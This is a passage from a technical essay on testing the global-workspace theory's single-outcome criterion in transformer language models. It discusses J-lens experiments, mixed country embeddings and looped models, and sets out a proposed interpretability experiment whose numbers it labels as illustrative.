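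J-lens vectors reduce this risk because they come from averages over many texts rather than from a search for a direction that changes one answer. They don't remove it, since the averaging also selects for strong effects on later layers, and the network may respond strongly to a direction it rarely uses. It is therefore safer to test whether a loser has become usable by removing the winner and leaving the loser at its existing strength. If the researcher also inserts "zebra", an answer of "grass" may only show that the model can respond to the inserted signal.

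## Testing whether the outcome is settled once

If a researcher removes "panda" from a transformer's activations at one layer, a later layer may compute it again from the text. So a contest that looks settled at one point in the network can have a different result a few layers or words later. To apply the single-outcome criterion, which requires one settlement per episode, she must first decide how much of the transformer's processing counts as one episode.

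### What "once" can mean in a transformer

The J-space study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, treats layers and token positions as two dimensions of time. "Once" could therefore mean once per layer, per token position, per forward pass or per answer.

A single layer is too short a span for this test, because a result that the next layer overturns doesn't settle the outcome for the rest of the network. A whole answer is too long, because a model that lists Spain's neighbours has to move on from France to Portugal, much as people's thoughts change. A forward pass, one run through all the layers, seems more natural, but the number of passes depends on how the program runs. A model can read a 100-token prompt in one pass but needs about 100 passes to write the same tokens, even though each position ends up with the same activations.

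Token position is the most useful way to define an episode. If a contest takes place over several layers at one position, the episode consists of that contest and every later use of its result, either by higher layers at the same position or by attention heads at later positions.

But later positions can also bypass the result. The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ can affect a later position only in layers above $\ell$. Suppose a model reads "She walked to the bank and cast her fishing line" and settles on the financial meaning of "bank" by layer 30. A head in layer 10 at "line" can't use that result, but it can attend to the vector at "bank" as it stood after layer 9, before the competition was settled. The model can then settle on the river meaning at "line". The vector at "bank" keeps the financial meaning because later text can't change it.

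Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can retrieve anything an earlier layer computed at an earlier position, so the model's workspace doesn't need to keep past contents. Human memory has a much weaker version of this ability. For example, a cue can bring back a striped pattern that a person missed less than a second before.

### Mixing two countries

To see how a model settles on one of two contents, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a word that was partly one country and partly another. They used ordinary sentences, such as one about a country that someone's sister has always wanted to visit. They replaced the country's input embedding, the learned code with which the vector at that position begins, with a mixture:

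$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

If $B$ is China and $A$ is France, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives a mixture that is 30 per cent France. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the residual stream at the country's position in each layer.

They then measured how far the activation had moved along the line from pure China to pure France. If $h_\ell(\alpha)$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, this "projection share" is

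$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

The share is 0 for pure China and 1 for pure France. If the two pure states are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and a mixture produces $(3,2)$, the mixture's share is $12/16 = 0.75$. Its second coordinate doesn't affect the share, because it measures movement away from the line through the pure states. A share near 1 therefore shows that the state has moved about as far towards France as the pure French state, but the state may also represent something else.

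In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at a threshold. The J-lens readouts changed at a similar depth. A few layers in, the country names appeared in the readouts for unmixed inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By 38 per cent of the depth, at least one of the two names appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

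Gurnee and colleagues measured the sharpness by the change in $\alpha$ needed to raise the share from 0.1 to 0.9. This "transition width" is 0.8 if the share equals $\alpha$, and close to zero if the state jumps from one country to the other. The width fell steeply between about 21 and 42 per cent of the network's depth. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors sharpened somewhat earlier than the part outside the J-space.

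In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) repeated many of the J-space experiments on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer with 64 layers. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times in each pass, and Huginn-0125 ran its core of four layers 16 times in these tests. The transition width was 0.10 in Qwen, 0.55 in Ouro and 0.76 in Huginn, whose transition was hardly sharper than none.

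Sharp transitions therefore occur in some models besides Claude, but not in all. Workspace theorists attribute ignition in the brain to loops, yet the two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, had the more gradual transitions. This comparison is weak evidence about loops in general, because Ouro and Huginn are also about a tenth of Qwen's size or less, and their makers trained them differently. A version of Ouro with further training in reasoning had a transition width of only 0.20. The width in the scrambled control for this experiment also narrowed, from 0.24 to 0.12, so the extra training may have made the model's responses more abrupt in general.

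### Why the most ambiguous inputs split into two groups

An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation lies halfway between the two countries, or that half lie near one country and half near the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took the most ambiguous value of $\alpha$ for each pair of countries and examined the individual sentences. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many of those for the rest of the activation were still in between. In later layers, the shares for both parts had split.

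This resembles the two levels of brain activity that the experiment with faint vowels found near the threshold of hearing, but the variation has a different source. The same sound can produce either level in a listener's brain on different occasions, whereas a transformer given the same input computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Any random choice of tokens happens only after the last layer. The outcomes here differed because the sentences and the pairs of countries differed.

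Two groups are also what a sharp boundary would produce if its location varied between sentences. Suppose the transition width is 0.1 and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a share lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only if that sentence's threshold is within 0.05 of 0.5. This is true of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 25 \text{ per cent}$$

of the sentences, and the other 75 per cent lie near one country or the other. The split therefore adds little evidence of ignition beyond the sharp boundary itself.

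### Sharp boundaries in ordinary prediction

Similar boundaries occur in language models when the model only has to predict the next word. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the activation after the first layer at the last position of each of two prompts, then moved from one activation to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation was from that of the first prompt.

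With the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts "stable regions". With two similar prompts, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

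They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models gave almost straight lines, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

The choice between "very" and "in" determines what kind of word comes next, which is a routine task for a language model. If this choice also produces a sharp boundary, then a sharp boundary between France and China is weak evidence that either country has entered a workspace. Such boundaries may only show that trained networks sort their inputs into categories. Maia and Cleeremans made a similar point about all-or-none results in the brain.

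However, Janiak and colleagues measured the output after the last layer, so their results don't rule out ignition. The jump could have arisen in the middle layers through the same process that separates France from China. Because France and China are both countries, they might behave more like "mist" and "dust", but Claude might separate that pair sharply too, since the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

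A fairer comparison would mix the members of each of two pairs in the same model. One pair could be concepts that enter the J-space, such as two countries. The other could differ in a property that the model uses without its name entering the J-space, such as verb tense. If tense became all-or-none at the same depth and just as abruptly as the countries, the boundary would have no special connection with the workspace. If tense stayed graded while the countries separated, the case for ignition would be stronger.

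The activation outside the J-space also separated, but slightly later. This could mean that the J-space settles first and then causes the rest of the network to settle the same way, as an ignited workspace is supposed to do, or that two parts of one process became measurable at different depths. To decide between these explanations, a researcher could hold the two countries' J-space coordinates at their intermediate values throughout the middle layers. If the rest of the activation then did not separate, its outcome would depend on the J-space.

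### Graded strength

Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the J-space. They wrote their first draft before the experiment with mixed countries and kept this assessment when they added its results. They expect entry to be all-or-none and to depend on whether other contents already occupy the limited space.

The proposed test is to present one stimulus at different strengths, such as an image with more or less contrast. The early layers should respond more strongly as the contrast rises, while the image should appear in the J-space abruptly, at a threshold. Researchers would then present the image many times at that threshold and check whether the J-space contains it fully on some runs and not at all on others.

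The mixture experiment comes close to this test but leaves out the possibility that nothing enters. A mixture of France and China always contains a good deal of at least one country, so the model selects between two contents. In the human experiments, by contrast, a person shown a faint stimulus may perceive nothing. A text-only version could fade "France" towards the average embedding of many unrelated words. If the J-lens score for "France" rose in proportion to the word's strength in the embedding, entry would be graded, even though the choice between France and China is sharp.

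Repeated runs need some randomness, because identical runs would all give the same result. The researcher could add a little noise to the image or vary the surrounding text. She would also have to rule out that the two groups of results come only from a steep boundary that moves with the noise. One way is to hold each noise pattern fixed and measure the width of the transition. If every pattern gives a steep transition at its own threshold, the model behaves like an ordinary classifier with a noisy input.

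### How much the J-space holds

The J-space holds more than one content at a time, so a single outcome is harder to explain than it would be in a workspace with room for only one. The number it holds depends on what researchers count. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from an increasing number of J-lens vectors until adding another improved the reconstruction less than adding one from a random set. In the middle layers, they typically reached this point at about 25 vectors.

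Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only "shark", the readouts contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Dehaene and Naccache suggest that such words describe facets of one "state of mind", so there are far fewer than 25 independent ideas. In the lists of unrelated words, about six words were readable across the middle layers and one or two in any single layer, which supports this view.

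The gap between six and two means that different layers at the same position can hold different list words, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this increases the effective capacity of the J-space. A consumer in layer 50 might then receive "violin" while one in layer 70 receives "harbour". This would violate the single-outcome criterion if the two words were competing to answer one question. But words on a list can coexist, so finding them in different layers doesn't show whether the outcome is settled once.

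Colours displaced animals and dominated the readouts after a single colour word. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category, the old category disappeared within a few words of the switch. So the J-space can settle on one topic after another, much as the contents of a human workspace change, but each outcome lasts only until the text changes topic.

These counts depend heavily on the method. In the open models, Wang and Reid found that about 0.7 words from such lists were readable at a time in Qwen, 2.4 in Ouro and 1.8 in Huginn. When they counted the words needed to rebuild the activation, the figures rose to 2.0, 4.9 and 3.6. They compare these figures with the original study's 25, but that study counted active vectors rather than remembered words, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

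Wang and Reid also argue that the lens cannot show content that the model holds but isn't using for the next token, because the lens measures effects on the output. This seems too strong for the original lens, which averages effects over many texts and later positions. That lens showed "orange" while Claude was copying an unrelated sentence and thinking about citrus fruit. But it could miss content that the model stores in a form with little average effect on what it says.

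### Two tasks at once

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a more direct test of competition. If the workspace is limited, holding one concept should make it harder to hold another, as when people respond late to the second of two stimuli. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, $3^2-2$. They then checked which contents were in the top ten J-lens readouts at each copied token.

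| Contents | Chance that the second is present where the first is | Same chance when each task came in its own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts hardly affected each other. The concept and the answer to the sum mostly appeared at different tokens. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, the fruit words appeared at "ook" in "crookedly" and the answer at the following "on". Over the whole sentence, the concept and the answer both usually reached the J-space, though the answer did so on only 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model had just the sum to do.

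The J-space often carries only one of the two tasks at a single token, but it carries both over the whole sentence. A researcher would therefore find a fairly clear winner if they defined an episode as one token, but no winner if they defined it as one answer.

The result only partly matches the prediction of Dehaene and Naccache, who expected two concepts to interfere with each other, because holding two concepts caused almost no interference. They also leave open whether the limits resemble human ones. In the open models, the computed answer appeared alongside a concept in at most 3 of 21 trials, which may just mean that these smaller models can't do the sum silently.

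Rankings can also make the competition look stronger than it is. Suppose "lemon" is eighth in the readout. If silent arithmetic adds "nine", "seven", "equals", "math" and "answer" above it, "lemon" drops to thirteenth, out of the top ten, even if its own score hasn't changed. The same problem arises when colours displace animals.

Wang and Reid found an example of this in Qwen. In the top eight readouts, related but unspoken words became much rarer than spoken ones towards the end of the network. When they rebuilt the activations from J-lens vectors, the decline disappeared, so they concluded that competition for the eight places had caused it. Crowding is less likely to explain the whole result for arithmetic, because two concepts also add words to the readout, yet they barely displaced each other. Measuring the strength of "lemon" directly, with and without the sum, would show how much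 of the effect is not due to crowding.

### When later layers reopen a contest

Experiments with looped models show that an outcome can be overturned within a single pass. Wang and Reid repeated the test in which one swap should change the answers to several questions. Qwen's answers followed the swap in 42 per cent of trials, close to Claude's 40 per cent. In Ouro, swapping the contents in loops 2, 3 and 4 worked in 38 per cent of trials, but swapping them only in loop 2 worked in 21 per cent.

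Failed swaps in loop 2 had often worked temporarily. At the end of loop 2, the answer matching the inserted content had a median rank of 7. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back in first place. The later loops had apparently recomputed the original content from the text.

Swapping only in loop 4 worked in 25 per cent of trials. The rest failed for a different reason, because the original answer already ranked first by then and the swap raised its rival only to a median rank of 11. The outcome in Ouro therefore becomes harder to change as the loops go on, but it doesn't become final at any single point. Countries were an exception, since the swap succeeded in 31 of 48 trials when made only in loop 2 and in 33 when made in all three loops.

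Huginn keeps an outcome only while the input supports it. The model feeds an encoding of the prompt back into its core at every repetition. When Wang and Reid replaced this encoding with one from a prompt that differed by a single word, the final answer changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the change after 12 of the 16 repetitions. When they stopped feeding in the encoding after the eighth repetition, the answer's rank fell sharply within one repetition.

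Content that ignites in the brain is supposed to outlast its stimulus, as the first target does in the attentional blink. Huginn's answer did not persist in this way. It looked stable only because the model kept recomputing it from the same input.

The same method would work in a standard transformer. The swaps in Claude covered a broad band of layers, so they don't show whether a brief change would last. A researcher could replace France with China in just a few layers after the point where the two countries separate. If China remained through the later layers, the competition at that position would be settled, but if France returned, a later layer would have reopened it.

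### Asking several questions about one mixture

The experiment with mixed countries shows that the state at one position settles on a country, but not that all later computations receive the same one. Attention heads in the first third of the layers can still copy the unresolved mixture from that position. A question about the country's capital and a question about its language could then each start a new competition between the countries.

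To test this, a researcher could ask each question separately after the same mixed sentence and find the value of $\alpha$ at which its answer switches. If a single competition determines both answers, they should switch at nearly the same value. If instead the capital switched from Beijing to Paris at 0.42 and the language switched from Chinese to French at 0.57, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the model would name Paris as the capital and Chinese as the language.

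This comparison works even if a sentence favours France in every contest, which could make separate contests agree most of the time. But small differences between thresholds are not enough to show that the contests are separate. With a transition width of 0.1, the state passes through intermediate values over that range, and one consumer's answer may change at a slightly higher level of France than another's. The gap of 0.15 in the example is wider than the transition, so this can't explain it.

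If the thresholds differ, she could repeat the test while stopping heads in the first third of the layers from attending to the country's position. Later positions could then read only the settled state. If the two answers then switched at the same threshold, the original difference would have come from the unresolved mixture in the early layers.

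## Applying the three tests to one contest

None of the transformer experiments described so far applied all three tests to the same contest. The experiment proposed below would do so, using a passage that conflicts with something the model learned in training. Its numbers are invented except those attributed to a named study.

The passage reads: "The Alhambra is a palace in Japan. It has thick walls and many fountains. A guide has been waiting at the Alhambra since dawn." The model learned in training that the Alhambra is in Spain, so "Japan" and "Spain" are the candidate contents. The researcher adds five questions to the passage, one per run.

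| Question | Form of the answer | If Japan prevails | If Spain prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is the guide in? | a name | Japan | Spain |
| Which currency do shops there use? | the letter of one of two options | yen | euro |
| Do people there drive on the left? | yes or no | yes | no |
| What is that country's dialling code? | a number | 81 | 34 |
| How would a local greet the guide? | a sentence | in Japanese | in Spanish |

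The questions don't name the palace, because the name could make the model recall Spain again. They also avoid phrases such as "according to the passage", which would decide the contest in advance. *Task Matters* found that the same statement can help or harm a model's performance, depending on whether the task requires the text or memory. A sixth question asks how long the guide has been waiting. The answer is the same in both versions, so an intervention that changes it has done general damage.

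### The procedure

The researcher first checks that the model represents both versions. She trains probes to read the stated country and the remembered country at the second mention of "Alhambra", and tests them on buildings that were not in the training set. With ten possible countries, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the probes are right 95 per cent of the time for the stated country and 80 per cent for the remembered one. If she replaces the Alhambra with an invented palace, accuracy for the remembered country should fall to about 10 per cent, since the model has no country to remember for it.

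She then follows the strengths of the two countries through the layers to find where one begins to dominate, which may be late. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models use answers supplied by tools or users. The supplied answer reached the position where the model gives its own answer at 79 per cent of the network's depth in Llama and 81 per cent in Qwen. In Claude, by contrast, mixtures of two countries settled at about 38 per cent. If the contest between "Japan" and "Spain" at "Alhambra" does not settle until 80 per cent, only the top fifth of the layers can use the result to answer the questions, which leaves little room to work out a dialling code.

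At the layer where one country begins to dominate, she swaps the strengths of Japan and Spain and records all five answers. She separately counts any answers that fit neither country, such as "dollars", as *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) does in its experiments on conflicts between context and memory. Otherwise, a swap that only disrupted the model could look like a partial success.

To test exclusion, she holds Japan's strength at "Alhambra" fixed and strengthens the memory of Spain in the early layers. She fixes only Japan's strength because fixing the whole vector would also block a route through which Spain might reach the questions. She then removes Japan at its source and checks whether Spain replaces it, using the invented palace as a comparison.

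Finally, she repeats the experiment with 40 differently worded passages in which the two versions are nearly tied. Kawada and Kellis offer a formula that can help her find such passages. For Japan's advantage over Spain, measured in logits, it becomes

$$\text{final advantage} = w \times \text{advantage before the passage} + \text{effect of the passage}$$

The weight $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models tested on arithmetic. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 here and the model favours Spain by 6 before it reads the passage. Memory then contributes 3 towards Spain. A passage that contributes 7 towards Japan gives Japan a clear lead of 4, and one that contributes 3 produces a tie.

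She can adjust that effect by changing how often and how convincingly the passage places the palace in Japan. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects published results showing how much this matters. In one study, models answered from memory 47 per cent of the time when researchers only replaced a name in the text. In another, models followed a fluently written false passage 96 per cent of the time.

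She has to look for the dominant layer again in these passages, because heads that favoured the text may now favour memory, and vice versa. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, the combined effect of several interventions also doesn't always equal the sum of their separate effects.

### What three hypotheses predict

If there is *one contest for global access*, one country wins at "Alhambra" and reaches every question with a strength of 4, while the other drops to 0. If there are *separate local contests*, both countries remain at "Alhambra", and each question has its own contest with the same kind of result. If there is *a shared bias without a contest*, both countries reach every question, and each answer depends on the difference between their strengths. In clear trials that difference is $7 - 3 = 4$, so under all three hypotheses the model gives Japan's answer to each question with 98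 per cent probability.

| Measurement | One contest | Separate contests | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries decodable in early layers | yes | yes | yes |
| Where one country silences the other | at "Alhambra" | separately for each question | nowhere |
| Answers that change after a swap at "Alhambra" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of Japan's answer when memory rises from 3 to 5 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
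| Strength of Spain at "Alhambra" when she removes Japan | rises from 0 to 4 | stays at 3 | stays at 3 |
| Near ties: probability of Japan's answer within one passage | 98% for all five questions, or 2% for all five | 98% for some, 2% for others | 62% for all five, or 38% for all five |
| Near ties: passages with five matching answers, choosing the likeliest answer | 40 of 40 | 2 or 3 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
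| Near ties: the same, drawing answers at random by probability | 36 or 37 of 40 | 2 or 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The swap can't distinguish the hypotheses, because it reverses whatever the questions receive. Strengthening the loser separates the shared bias from the other two. With memory at 5, Japan's advantage falls from 4 to 2 and the probability of its answer to

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 88 \text{ per cent}$$

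Weakening Japan from 7 to 5 would also have caused a drop of 2, so the loser's relative influence $L_i$ is 1 for every question. In a contest, $L_i$ is 0 as long as Japan remains the stronger candidate.

The last row shows what happens near a tie. With one contest, each question follows the common winner with a probability of 0.982. All five answers match in

$$0.982^5 + 0.018^5 \approx 91 \text{ per cent}$$

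of the passages. With separate contests, each question is equally likely to favour either country, and the proportion is $2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 6$ per cent. This assumes that each contest has enough noise of its own to outweigh any bias they share.

For the shared bias, suppose every passage favours one country by 0.5, since an exact tie is hard to achieve. This gives the favoured answer a probability of 62 per cent, and all five match in

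$$0.622^5 + 0.378^5 \approx 10 \text{ per cent}$$

of the passages.

Studies of existing models provide some evidence for the second and third hypotheses. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between facts a model had learned in training, and located them in the last few layers of all four models tested. It suggests, but does not claim to prove, that different circuits retrieve different facts and the strongest signal determines the prediction. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt a supplied answer mainly by promoting it, an effect nine times larger than the suppression of the true answer. If the Alhambra passage works the same way, the memory of Spain may stay strong even when every answer fits Japan.

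### Why one answer can hide two contents

A model has to produce one token at a time, whatever state it is in. Always choosing the most likely answer turns a slight preference for Japan, 62 to 38 per cent, into five answers for Japan, so the shared bias looks exactly like a single contest. Drawing answers at random makes the same bias look much like separate contests, with 4 matching passages instead of 2 or 3.

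In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed Llama-3 70B a mixture of addition problems answered in digits, English, French and Spanish. For a new problem, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 52 per cent in digits, 13 per cent in English, 11 per cent in French and 22 per cent in Spanish. Looking only at the most likely answer would wrongly suggest that the model had settled on one form.

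Xiong and colleagues also looked at the vectors that represent the task inside a smaller model, Llama-3 8B. When the examples came equally from several tasks, these vectors lay roughly midway between those for the single tasks, so the model had apparently not chosen a task even internally. But once it has produced the first token, the rest of the answer tends to follow one task, so a full answer can make the model's earlier internal state look more settled than it was.

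The researcher should therefore record the probabilities of both answers at the first token where they differ. In a contest, one should be near 1 and the other near 0 even when the evidence is almost balanced, whereas under a shared bias both should change gradually with the evidence. For the greeting, she can compare the probabilities of a Japanese and a Spanish opening before the model writes either.

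### When later components compensate

Removing a component can do less damage than expected because later components change their outputs in ways that partly compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that directly added 2 to a logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

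In the Alhambra experiment, compensation might make Japan seem to persist after the researcher removes it. It could also raise the answers for Spain, which would look as if removing Japan had ended the suppression of Spain. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across ordinary text but described it as imperfect and noisy, so the researcher can't correct for it with a fixed percentage.

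A newer explanation suggests a remedy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the compensating components don't switch on after a removal. They were opposing the removed signal all along, and their opposition shrinks with it. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on judgements of whether a statement is true, and described a component's contribution to the correct verdict as

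$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the main signal has its normal value, 0 when it favours neither verdict and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on this signal. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and 1 when the signal is neutral. Comparing only these two values would suggest that the component had come to the rescue, although it followed the same line throughout. Of the 81 later components they tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well.

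The researcher should therefore weaken Japan in steps. If one contest suppresses Spain, Spain's strength should stay at 0 while Japan falls from 7 to 4, then jump once Japan drops below 3. If a component only opposes Japan in proportion to its strength, the answers should shift towards Spain by a similar amount at every step. Removing Japan completely could give nearly the same final result in both cases. She should also keep Japan's strength within the range that occurs naturally, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the linear relationship no longer held once the signal passed its value for the opposite verdict.

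### Activations outside the normal range

A swap can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that all lie within a circle. If the radius is 1, the states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both normal, but taking the first number from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They found that three common methods of intervention also produced states outside the normal range.

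An abnormal state can produce the expected answer through a pathway that normal states never use, as in the earlier example of a patch that opened an unused route to "grass". Grant and colleagues add that the same change can be harmless in one context and alter behaviour in another. Each question here is a different context, so a swap might work properly for the country and the currency but change the dialling code through an accidental pathway.

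The library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal ones, taking account of how its components usually vary together, and flags distances above 2. It counts a flagged patch as a problem if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference being studied. A fixed limit of 2 is doubtful for large vectors, since a normal state with 100 independent components typically lies about 10 from the average. A better limit would come from unpatched runs, for example the distance that 95 per cent of them stay within. If a swap exceeds that limit, the researcher can instead use a state recorded from a passage in which Spain won naturally.

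### Copies elsewhere in the passage

The swap changes the country at the second "Alhambra", but "Japan" is still in the first sentence. If the currency stays at yen, the model may have taken its answer from that sentence. The researcher can repeat the swap while blocking attention from the question's tokens to the first two sentences. The model should still correctly answer how long the guide has been waiting, because that information is in the third sentence.

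Suppose 40 per cent of the answers follow the ordinary swap, and 90 per cent follow it when the first two sentences are blocked. This would mean that the model can use the copy of the country at "Alhambra" to answer the questions, but normally relies partly on other copies. It would be evidence for availability and against the idea that one settled result supplies every answer.

Another copy may lie at the same position but outside the J-space. In Llama, Kawada and Kellis found that the J-space held none of the state that determined whether the model adopted a supplied answer, and they found the same separation in Qwen. A swap limited to J-lens vectors could therefore fail even if the model has a shared variable for the country. She should swap the J-space part and the remainder separately, then both together.

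### Questions that share an answer format

If all five questions required a yes or no, the answers might agree only because they shared a mechanism for producing "yes". Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons carried between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the total effect on a true-or-false verdict, depending on the model. Changing such a neuron could reverse all five answers without changing which country the model represents.

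The different formats in the Alhambra experiment reduce this risk, but the wording of a question can still bias the answer. A model that tends to answer "yes" will seem to favour Japan when asked whether people drive on the left. In half of the runs, the researcher can ask whether people drive on the right, which makes "yes" the answer for Spain. She can also swap the letters that label the two currencies. If the answers keep matching the same country, a preference for a word or letter can't explain them.

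### Reading mixed results

Real results will probably not match any column of the table exactly, but the graded measures can show which part of a hypothesis failed. In the examples below, a question counts as reached if $r_i$, which measures how far the swap moves its answer towards the other country, is above 0.5. The agreement $\kappa$ is calculated from the most likely answers in the near-tied passages.

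| Questions reached | Loser's influence $L_i$ | Agreement $\kappa$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 for every pair | One contest, with a weak leak from the loser |
| All but the greeting | 0.1 | 0.8 for every pair of the other four | One contest with wide but incomplete access |
| 5 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 for every pair | Wide access to both countries and a shared bias |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 1 within two groups of questions, 0 between them | Two contests, each serving several questions |

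If only the greeting fails to follow the swap, that needn't count against a workspace, since the language of a text was also the exception when Gurnee and colleagues swapped Spanish for French. She could ask for something less practised, such as a greeting that a Japanese or Spanish guide would find too formal. If that answer followed the swap, the failure would be specific to the routine greeting.

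In the last row, the country, currency and dialling code might always agree with one another, and driving and the greeting might always agree with each other, but the two groups would agree only by chance. Averaging agreement over all pairs would hide the two groups, as it would for the split-brain patient.

A sixth question that depends on the conflict could show whether the model can still use the losing version for checking. Kawada and Kellis found that models often rejected a supplied answer when asked to check it, but adopted it when solving the problem. In one set of logical problems, they adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the answers they had correctly rejected. If the model uses Japan for all five answers but says that the passage is mistaken about the palace, Spain has lost the contest over those answers but is still available for checking.

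That wouldn't necessarily violate the single-outcome criterion, because checking the passage requires comparing both versions. If the check still depended on Spain while she held Japan fixed, that would be evidence against exclusion. She should ask the question in a separate run, before the model has given any other answer, because Kawada and Kellis also found that after an intervention alters a model's answer, its stated verdict can change to match.
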